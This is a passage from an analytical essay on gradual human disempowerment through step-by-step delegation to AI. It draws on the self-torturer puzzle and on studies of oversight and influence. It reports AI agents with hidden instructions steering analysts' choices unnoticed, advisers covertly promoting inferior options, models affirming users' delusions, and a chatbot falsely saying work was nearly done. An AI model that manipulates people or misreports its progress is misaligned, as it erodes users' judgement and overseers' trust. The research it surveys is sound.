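Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. In its sample of single actions, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of those from the simplest tasks and 67% of those from the most complex. Claude judged this from the context of each action, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

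Reversibility matters most for disempowerment, because disempowerment becomes permanent when people can't reverse it. The low figure for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, is reassuring about accidents because it means that someone can correct an agent's typical mistake. But the researchers could examine these actions only in isolation, not how they combined. A company might be able to undo every change its agents had made this year and still be unable to work without agents.

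The invented agency could likewise reverse any one delegation but not all of them. Suppose it has enough spare staff to run ten classes of decision. At stage 400 it can truthfully report that it could take back any one class it has delegated, but it could not take back more than ten at once. A register that marked each class "reversible" would be correct on every line but would mislead the public about how much of the delegation could be reversed.

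Anthropic's proposed oversight metric covers people's ability to intervene in what agents do, which is useful to know but different from their ability to do an agent's work once it has stopped. There is some evidence on the second ability, but it consists of reported worries rather than test results. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, participants could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones, and many feared losing deeper skills such as writing and critiquing code.

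### What measurement changes

Measurement still solves part of the problem. An auditor can check whether an agency has followed a rule that AI may decide no more than 300 classes, whereas people can keep arguing about whether it has "kept meaningful control". Regular counts also reveal trends that are hard to notice from day to day. An official who is told that handover 313 changes almost nothing can reply that the agency made 60 such handovers last year and 120 this year, and ask how much its managers expect to have handed over in five years.

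But an agency can stay within a numerical limit without keeping control. If it were near its limit of 300, it could merge two delegated classes into one and then delegate another. It could also have an official click "approve" on every AI decision and record them all as human decisions. The approval log wouldn't show whether she noticed how far she was deferring to the AI. Researchers have to test that by experiment. Product changes can also make figures from different years hard to compare. Since Anthropic made AI review the default on several plans in August 2026, a new survey of auto-approval would partly measure that default instead of users' trust.

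A precisely measured quantity can also be the wrong one to limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much work people can delegate to them.

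Sometimes the scale is too short to show how far things have gone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test of how long a task a model can complete, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the most it could measure without devising new tasks.

Even where records exist, the public may not be able to read them. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises what remained. After 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending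 on how one analysed the benchmarks. If experts with this much access can't tell whether the pace has barely increased or nearly tripled, an outsider is unlikely to detect anything as subtle as lost influence from the published part. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would help if they could also publish what they found.

The agency could measure the loss of control more directly by returning delegated classes to the staff for a trial. Suppose it picks 100 delegated classes at random at stage 200 and finds that the staff can run 95. At stage 400 it repeats the test, and the staff can run only 70. Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of 25 percentage points. But the drop averages only an eighth of a point per handover, and the agency would need more than a million trials to detect a difference that small between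 two neighbouring stages. It has only a few hundred delegated classes to test.

So measurement weakens the puzzle without removing it. The agency can learn that the last 200 handovers together considerably reduced its staff's ability to take over, without waiting for anyone to feel the loss. It can't learn from this how much handover 401 will reduce that ability, because the drop may have come from a few important classes of decisions or from all of them, and the next class may be unlike any of them. Even a perfect series of tests wouldn't settle how much efficiency makes up for a given loss of ability, and the agency needs to know that before it can say whether handover 401 is a gain.

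## Whether people notice the influence they lose

A log of approvals can't show how far the officials who sign it defer to AI, but the officials could report losing influence if they noticed it. Quinn and Parfit stipulate that nobody feels a single turn of the dial, but whether people notice when they lose influence over a decision is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it.

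### Analysts whose agent took sides

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action has caused. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for the farms of a fictional cooperative, then had to recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

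Producing the estimate involved four choices on which competent analysts could disagree, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts could measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and could count all farms equally or give more weight to large producers. They also had to decide which farms the estimate should cover and which of two standard methods of comparison to use.

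Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of these choices and in the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, describes the hidden instructions, which required the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, leave the data unaltered and switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

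Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have chosen that option about half the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. So unless some analysts chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin flip had made the agent favour the other option.

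Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the recommendation itself. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend the policy their agent favoured, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to one of roughly 35 points. But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%. This result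 is striking but needs repeating with more people.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which weakens the safeguard against choosing a convenient analysis later. This matters more for the borderline results than for the 72-point gap. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts.

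An ordinary agent has no instructions to favour one side, so it may push less hard, but it still has preferences. KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

### What the analysts knew about their own choices

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

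Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully capture its influence. That seems right, but the 15% figure doesn't show that the other analysts were unaware of any influence. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will give reasons for that measure rather than mention that the agent suggested it. Nearly half of the analysts also did not rate the recommendation as more their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or merely went along.

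None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position, which is the clearest evidence that they were unaware of its influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately but didn't know that a coin flip had largely determined them.

Many of the analysts may never have formed an opinion of their own, which would make it hard for them to notice the agent's influence. In 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

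People overlooked this kind of influence long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

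### Conversations that users rate highly

Researchers can't run hidden randomised experiments in millions of private conversations, so the evidence about everyday use is observational. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This condition is much more personal than the loss of human influence over economies and states, and it may be temporary.

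An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in these ways. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For example, the AI might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against her. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000.

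About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of each message to a romantic interest, sent it, and came back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate "potential" with a doctor, who could disempower a patient because she controls his access to drugs and much of what he understands about his illness. Whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he considers his interest, so "potential" does not mean that anyone came to harm. Sharma and colleagues also do not regard deference itself as disempowering, since people often have good reason to defer.

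The rates are also approximate. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a conversation that humans rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would count as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. But their method only detects harm that a user reveals in the same conversation. Users who never notice that their judgement has shifted will not express regret, so the method is least able to detect the kind of loss most relevant here.

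In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, partly because the method counts expressions of regret among those signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave favourable ratings.

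Most of these users knew they were handing over a judgement, since they asked the AI what to do or who was right. Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude going along. A person can know she is delegating a decision and still not realise that the answer doesn't reflect her values.

### Users who feel more capable

People who use AI every day often report that it gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded their experiences in video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices.

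They most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. They felt better at completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing their emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better at dealing with institutions, but a parent in Singapore had learned enough about autism services to question whether clinicians had the right expertise.

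These perceived gains mattered more to people than the AI's mistakes. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult and realise much more of her potential.

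It would be patronising to dismiss all of this as illusion. The same tool can increase people's influence in some settings and reduce it in others. The parent in Singapore had little influence over the clinicians before, so AI may well have added some. The analysts in the trial, by contrast, were doing work in which they had traditionally made the choices.

Some participants also noticed possible losses. An American who used AI for data analysis caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Many feared becoming dependent or losing skills. Their gains were mostly personal. A German actor felt powerless over what AI would do to society, and participants generally did not think that using AI gave them more say over the labour market, government or the technology itself, which are the areas that most concern writers on gradual disempowerment.

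Beacock and colleagues, whose work Google funded, accept that some of the perceived gains may be illusory or short-lived. They chose people who already used AI daily, so they would have missed anyone who had tried it, felt worse off and stopped. Participants with the least stable lives tended to report the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common among users who showed signs of vulnerability. If these two groups are similar, feeling empowered is a particularly poor guide for those most at risk.

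### Three grades of imperceptibility

A loss of influence is *unnoticed* if the person affected isn't aware of it at the time. It is *detectable by experiment* if researchers can reveal it by comparing people under different conditions. It is *visible in aggregate* if it shows up in totals or averages across many people or decisions. A loss can be all three, as when a survey of a whole town would reveal a change that nobody there notices.

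The trial supports the view that people can lose influence largely without noticing, even though an experiment can easily detect the loss. The imperceptible pain in Quinn's and Parfit's cases is different. The self-torturer can compare two neighbouring settings, but the difference is too small for him to feel. The agent's effect on the analysts was very large, but they missed it because each of them experienced only one condition of the trial and couldn't repeat the analysis with a fresh mind.

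That obstacle is easier to overcome. An official can write down which way she leans before she consults an agent, or ask the agent for the best case against its own suggestion. An agency could also give two officials agents that argue for opposite sides and see whether the officials decide differently. Similar methods would not help the self-torturer feel a one-step increase in current.

Even people who try both conditions may not notice what they lose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods on behalf of volunteers, after Claude had interviewed each volunteer about what to buy and sell. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people represented by a weaker model, Haiku, got clearly worse prices than those represented by Opus. Yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost equally, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus. Of 28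 people who had used both models, 17 preferred their run with Opus and 11 their run with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The people who got worse prices did not notice the loss, though it was visible in a comparison of average prices.

Totals are less conclusive when their cause is unknown. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have started handing over more of their judgement, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Usage records that show only that people delegate more also leave the cause unknown.

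The harmless-steps argument depends on small differences, such as that between an agency that has delegated 312 classes of decision and one that has delegated 313. None of these studies tested that kind of difference, and a single extra handover might well be imperceptible in Quinn's strict sense. But the studies do give reason to doubt that people would notice a large loss of influence. Officials who wait until they feel less influential may therefore wait too long.

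### Whether deferring on an open question is a harm

Both options in each of the trial's decisions were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. She may even have done better work. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative that wanted a sound report quickly would have good reason to prefer the analysts with agents.

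Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about hypothetical financial or emotional decisions. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and at least 75% of users still called them helpful. Some participants suspected an ulterior motive without being prompted.

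People who defer on open questions may also defer when there is a right answer, because they have to think about a question to find out which kind it is. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's work. Their expertise could help them find errors in the test, but in the trial there was nothing wrong with the option the agent favoured, which may be why experience offered so little protection there.

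Deference can also do harm when many people defer to the same agent. Suppose a board asks five analysts to choose between two equally defensible measures. If each chooses independently and is equally likely to pick either, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If they all use agents that favor the same measure, and each analyst follows that preference 86% of the time, all five will agree about 47% of the time. The board may think five experts reached the same conclusion independently when their agreement mostly reflects one model's default. Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly worried about research on AI safety, where people use AI to help judge AI.

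The agency's register may therefore overstate how much its staff still decide. Suppose the agency has delegated 300 classes and its officials decide the other 700 with an assistant's help. If those officials are as easily led as the analysts, a different assistant would reverse about 72% of their open choices, but the register would still list all 700 classes under human control.

Some open choices also involve values. Counting every farm equally gives small farms more influence on the result, while weighting by production gives large farms more. Statistics can't settle which the cooperative should care about more. Its members might be content to toss a coin between two standard methods of comparison, in which case they lose nothing if an agent picks one. But they would probably object to a coin toss over whose farms count for more, and they have much the same reason to object to a software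 default that none of them chose.

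## How a rational chooser can stop: resolutions, plans and vague projects

Even an agency whose staff noticed every loss of influence would need a reason to stop at one stage rather than the next. Suppose it plans to stop at stage 300. When it gets there, stage 301 offers another unit of value and otherwise looks much the same. If that was a good enough reason to move from 299 to 300, it seems good enough for one more step. Quinn's self-torturer, who earns $10,000 each time he turns up a current that he can never turn down, has this problem at every setting.

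### Treating a plan as binding

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. He can find one by comparing settings far enough apart to feel different and seeing where the pain starts to outweigh the money. As White reports, Quinn held that a reasonable strategy "still binds" later if the person who adopted it correctly anticipated the facts, including facts about his preferences. The self-torturer knew from the beginning that at setting 300 he would want to go on to 301. When that happens, he has learned nothing new, so he has no reason to reconsider.

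The obvious objection is that the plan changes neither the pain nor the money. If going on to 301 would be better for a man who had never made a plan, it is hard to see why an earlier decision should make it worse for this man.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which sharpens the objection. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, so drinking would only make her ill. If she foresees this, she may be unable to form the intention. Similarly, a man at setting 0 who knows he will have good reason to leave setting 300 may be unable to intend to stop there.

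The American philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the best available plan and carries it out, even at points where he would have chosen differently without it. McClennen's main argument is that such people do better by their own preferences. In the toxin puzzle, a resolute person can win a million dollars and suffer only a day's illness. A resolute self-torturer stops at setting 300, as planned, with $3 million, while one who reconsiders every week may end up in agony.

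This shows that a resolute person does better, but not that the final act of restraint is rational. At 300, the man could reply that he would do better still if he had been resolute until now and then advanced just once more.

### Regret

If the man reasons that way at 300, he may well reason the same way at 301. The philosopher Michael Bratman turned this worry into a test for changing one's mind. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, Bratman thinks that someone may rationally keep to a plan he would now prefer to drop if he expects to regret dropping it and not to regret keeping it. A self-torturer who planned to stop at 25 should expect that if he passes 25 he will continue to 1,000. The test doesn't justify drinking the toxin, because a person who has the million dollars and stays well has nothing to regret.

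Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational man should expect to go that far. He knows that setting 1,000 is terrible, so if he is rational he will stop before he reaches it. Suppose he goes on to setting 26 and stops there. He has more money than he planned and can't feel any difference in pain, and it is hard to say what he did wrong.

An agency can use its own record to judge whether it will keep a limit. If it once set its limit at 100, raised it to 200 and is now discussing whether to go beyond 300, its officials have good reason to expect that they will raise it again. An agency that has always kept its limits has much weaker reason to refuse a single exception.

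### The chooser who never made a plan

White objects that Quinn's and Bratman's accounts don't cover a man who never made a plan. The man assumes that he will stop in good time, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no resolution, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White argues that his main mistake wasn't failing to plan, because an equally unprepared man who happened to stop in time would have avoided the main mistake.

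White therefore proposes that the self-torturer should choose as if he had been following a plan all along. He may advance only if the advance could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. To set the plan's stopping point, White borrows Carlson's rule that the man should stop at the highest setting that is better than every lower one. If he can't compare all the settings, he should compare settings spaced further apart, keeping the gaps as narrow as he can while still finding a clear point where his preference reverses.

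Suppose the agency's officials compare stages a hundred apart. They prefer stage 300 to stages 0, 100 and 200, but they prefer 200 to 400 or any later stage. A reasonable plan would have stopped at 300, so White's rule forbids handover 301 even if nobody made the plan. An official who wants to go on has to name a later stage that would be better than all the earlier ones, rather than just point to the extra unit.

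The rule asks people to consider options they can no longer choose, which is usually a mistake. White defends it with the example of someone who has promised to bring home milk. If the nearest shop closes early, he may go home without it. But if he missed the shop because he stopped for a beer, he ought to walk to one further away, even though the walk is equally inconvenient in both cases. He has to be able to justify everything he chose to do that evening, including stopping for the beer. Likewise, someone who moves from 399 to 400 has to be able to justify going from 0 to 400, because he knew what choices were coming.

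That argument is much stronger for the self-torturer than for an agency buying AI. White's rule and Quinn's principle both lapse when circumstances change in ways the chooser didn't foresee, and few agencies can predict what AI will be able to do in five years. Almost any new product could give an official an honest reason to say the old plan no longer applies. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, suggests that Bratman's test may handle new information better. If a self-torturer learns the pain is milder than he feared, he can revise his plan without expecting to regret it.

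### Aims that no single act achieves or ruins

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the man needs no plan, because many ordinary aims already work the way his does. Writing a book takes many hours, but skipping any one minute would not stop the author from finishing it. At many of those minutes she would rather do something else, and if she always did, she would never finish. Suppose that one Sunday she puts down the newspaper and goes back to work. She later realises she could have read another article and still finished the book, but she has no reason to regret her choice.

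Tenenbaum and Raffman call an aim like writing a book a vague project, meaning that no exact point marks its success and no single act achieves or ruins it. An author never reaches a minute at which she must write or lose the book. By contrast, someone who plans to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops on the route must stop at the seventh.

Someone with a vague project must do enough for it over the whole period, and may work on it at a particular moment even when something else would be better at that moment. Living without severe pain is a vague project for the self-torturer, so he may make any single advance, but not all of them. If he goes to 1,000, his pattern of choices is irrational even though no single choice is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality. He also wants to make enough money, so he shouldn't stop too early. Any stopping point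 that satisfies both aims is acceptable.

This account explains why a series differs from a single offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose back hurts as much as the self-torturer's device would at some fairly high setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and surely he may accept. Standard decision theory has to treat the injection like the corresponding step in the self-torturer's series, since the pain and the money are the same. But a single injection isn't part of a pattern that threatens Barry's hopes for a life without severe pain.

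White objects that they don't say when the permission applies. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation while a philosopher is writing an article in his office. The deadline is far off and he could easily write at home. Writing is part of a vague project, yet it would be absurd to stay. But a principle that requires him to leave, because leaving greatly helps one aim without setting back the other, also seems to require the self-torturer to take the money every time.

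A possible repair would grant the permission only when the competing attraction keeps coming back. The self-torturer gets a new offer every week, so always giving in would ruin his project, whereas the philosopher has to flee only once. On this version, an official could refuse a routine handover to protect the agency's self-government, but she could not refuse emergency help from AI during a flood for the same reason.

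### Whether the sorites comes back

The word "acceptable" is vague. If 400 is the last acceptable stopping point, then advancing from 400 to 401 ruins the project, and taking that step seems to violate the requirement after all. If there is no last acceptable point, it seems to follow that even 1,000 is acceptable. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that if there is an exact boundary, the man can't know where it is, so it doesn't affect whether he acts rationally given what he knows. This is fair, but someone who suspects that the boundary is close may still have to treat each advance as a risk.

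Elson argues that the puzzle is a sorites and that standard decision theory can handle it without special permissions. He starts with the philosopher Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. No single stone seems to matter, so the shepherd keeps putting off the work and never builds the cairn.

Elson then makes the case precise by supposing that a cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and there are ten hours of daylight. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. The claim "It is better to wait a little longer" is true until that moment, when it becomes false. If "cairn" is vague, the claim still becomes false at some point, although nobody can say exactly when.

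Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the comparison with a sorites. They said that the self-torturer asks at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, as well as looking for the point where pain becomes unbearable. Elson answers that the point where the money stops being worth the pain can be vague. There is then a zone of settings, each of which might be the best, and the self-torturer should stop anywhere inside it. He would clearly do better to continue until he reaches that zone, and he has clearly gone too far once he passes it.

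Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose each handover gains the agency one unit of value, but after n handovers it has lost influence worth 0.002n² units, or 2,000 units at stage 1,000. The net value is then n − 0.002n², which peaks at 125 units at stage 250 and is still 120 at stage 300. Now suppose the value of the influence lost by stage 1,000 is vague, and could be anything from 1,600 to 2,500 units. The best stage then lies between 200 and about 312. Stopping anywhere in that range leaves the agency at most about 31 units below the best result, so it has little reason to agonise over exactly where to stop.

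Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that Elson assumes the chooser's aims add up to a single total, which they deny. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, on The Brains Blog, Tenenbaum denies that there must be a last moment at which someone can stop listening to the radio without spoiling his baking.

Budolfson raises a different difficulty for the standard theory. Suppose someone starts exactly at the best setting and may advance once, with no further offers. By hypothesis, advancing would make him worse off, yet taking the $10,000 for a difference in pain that he can barely detect seems reasonable. Elson has a good reply available, because one step past a smooth peak leaves the chooser only very slightly worse off. In the agency's case, handover 251 gains 1 unit and loses 1.002. Accepting may seem reasonable only because such a small mistake is easy to forgive.

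Elson's account still doesn't cover truly imperceptible differences in pain, as he admits.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2016), Chappell raises a different objection to Tenenbaum and Raffman. He doubts that people aim at vague levels of success, and finds it strange to think that an author wants her book to be merely "sufficiently good". He thinks success in such aims comes in degrees. If so, every small loss counts a little against the aim, and there may be something wrong with a single step after all.

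### Good stopping points without a best one

In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2020) and later in her book, Andreou argues that a rational person only has to avoid ending up in a lower category than necessary, and doesn't have to find the best setting. If the great settings run roughly from 200 to 400, he may stop at 230 or at 380 without having to show that either is better than the next setting up.

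Budolfson objects that at 230 the self-torturer may not know that he has reached a great setting, since he has never lived with so much pain or so much money. Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell that he is past the best point, and then stop. He compares this to a game with a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Each day the player can stop or stay in. If she stays in, she wins $10,000 when the secret number is higher than that day's number, and otherwise loses $100. She should obviously keep playing until she loses.

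Budolfson's advice works when going too far does little harm. The player loses $100 at the end of a run that may have earned her millions. But the agency might lose 2,000 units trying to gain one more. By the time it can tell that it has gone too far, it may also have lost the ability to stop. It therefore has a reason to stop early in the range of good stages, even if that means giving up some gains.

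### The agency at stages 300 and 900

Suppose the agency's vague project is to stay able to govern itself. At stage 300 its staff are clearly not disempowered. The project allows officials to approve handover 301 or to refuse it, even though refusing means giving up a unit. It forbids only the approval of every proposal. A director who signs 301 is therefore not being irrational. But if the agency has approved all 300 proposals so far, and she can't describe one it would turn down, she has little reason to think it will stop in time.

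What the agency should do at stage 900 depends on whether it can still take decisions back. If it can, the project requires it to take back enough of them, though no particular class. If it can't, and self-government is already lost for good, Tenenbaum and Raffman's account awkwardly implies that the agency has no justification for refusing handover 901 and should collect the remaining 100 units. They say that a project can no longer justify a choice once nobody can complete it. For example, a dying author with only a few pages written can't use the book to justify spending her last hours typing.

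Elson distinguishes all-or-nothing desires from comparative ones. The shepherd's desire for a cairn is all or nothing, so once it is too late to finish, he may as well watch television. The self-torturer's desire for less pain is comparative, so even at setting 900 he has a reason not to go on to 901. The desire for self-government seems to be of both kinds. An agency may have permanently lost control of its goals, but staff who still decide 100 classes of cases have some influence left to protect.

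Andreou's account also gives a reason to stop at 900, provided that stage 900 is merely poor and stage 1,000 is terrible. Quinn's principle is less help, because the agency passed any reasonable stopping point long ago. White thinks his rule may also give no guidance to someone who has gone that far, but that it could be applied again from a later starting point. Officials at stage 900 could then ask what plan it would be reasonable to make now.

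Reviewers looking at the whole pattern, rather than at proposal 301 alone, would ask whether the agency would have accepted the move from stage 0 to stage 300 as a single package, and at which later stage it now expects to stop. They would also count refusals. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, an agency that is serious about governing itself must sometimes turn down a handover that looks worthwhile on its own, so a long record with no refusals is a warning sign even if every approval was sensible.

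### Why many choosers are harder to stop

All these accounts are about someone who faces the whole series of choices. An office that controls only one class of decision can at most resolve to keep that class. It may not regret breaking that resolution, because it gets all the gain from handing those decisions over and shares the loss with all the other offices.

White's argument also weakens, because it depends on someone who can answer for the whole course of action. Each office made only one handover and may be able to defend it well. A pattern of choices is top-down irrational only if it defeats a project of the person who chooses. If every office aims only to run its own service well, the pattern may defeat none of their projects, in which case no office is irrational in this sense. The pattern may completely defeat the citizens' project of governing themselves, but the citizens did not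 make the handovers.

A single agency whose directors change every few years falls in between. A new director inherits the stage her predecessor reached, but she never made his resolution, and Bratman's test gives her no reason to keep it if she expects to leave before there is anything to regret. White's rule works better here if the agency itself, rather than its current director, has to answer for the whole series. That requires a court, a legislature or some other body that knows where the agency started and can demand an explanation. An agency that wants its limit to outlast its director also has to write it into rules that her successor can't easily change.

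## Drawing an arbitrary limit on delegation and keeping to it

Any limit the agency writes into its rules needs a number, and nobody can show that 400 is better than 399 or 401. An official who wants one more handover can correctly point this out. But people accept many limits with the same weakness. A driver at 51 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, and a person is hardly more mature on their eighteenth birthday than on the day before.

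### A justified limit in an arbitrary place

Why there is a limit and why it lies where it does are different questions. Countries have an age of majority because small children can't manage their own affairs, most adults can, and testing everyone's maturity would be slow and easy to abuse. These are good reasons to set some age, probably in the late teens or early twenties, but they don't determine exactly which one. England used 21 until 1970 and has used 18 since.

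Limits like these are bright lines, which are precise, partly arbitrary in where they fall, easy to check, and set before anyone acts. Lawyers would call them rules. The alternative is a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", whose exact content a court decides afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more each time somebody has to work out what they require. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

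Suppose designing a cap on delegation takes the agency 60 days of work, and judging one proposal against the standard "keep the public in control" takes two days. The cap then takes less work if there are more than 30 proposals, and the agency may face 1,000. The standard is also weak against step-by-step delegation, because no single handover clearly breaches it. Officials could apply it conscientiously and still approve every handover.

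An arbitrary number can also help people agree. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such a choice is a focal point, an option that people pick because each expects the others to pick it. Officials who want to stop somewhere between 300 and 500 may each prefer a different number but still be willing to defend 400. If they give up 400 for 413, it is hard to see why anyone should expect them to keep to 413.

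*An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), describes how the line between nuclear and conventional weapons held for decades, although it did not match the damage the weapons could do. By about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. The US secretary of state John Foster Dulles had already called the line a "false distinction" in 1953 and wanted to remove it. Its defenders replied that once an army used any nuclear weapon, however small, there would be no natural place to stop. They opposed even harmless uses. In the 1970s American energy analysts dismissed without argument a plan to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns.

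The line against using nuclear weapons also grew stronger the longer it held. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the bomb in war for 19 years. In Schelling's reading, Johnson was treating those years as an investment that a single use would destroy. A delegation cap might gain some of the same authority if an agency had kept to it for 19 years.

But the nuclear line has advantages that a cap of 400 lacks. It separates none from one, and most people feel that it marks a difference in kind. Schelling gives other examples from war: a single company of American infantry would count as a greater act of participation than $5 billion worth of fuel and ammunition, and crossing a border "a little bit" is still crossing it. An agency that wants its limits to last would do well to combine its numerical cap with some outright prohibitions. For example, it could rule that AI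 never decides which class of decision to delegate next.

### What precision costs

A cap on the number of classes will be wrong in some cases. It forbids a 401st handover that may be harmless, such as the reprinting of lost permits, and allows a dangerous one among the first 400. Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive and underinclusive. A more detailed rule would produce fewer mistakes, and Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is a separate question from whether its content is settled in advance. The agency could list every class that AI may decide, but the list would take longer to write, and people could dispute each entry.

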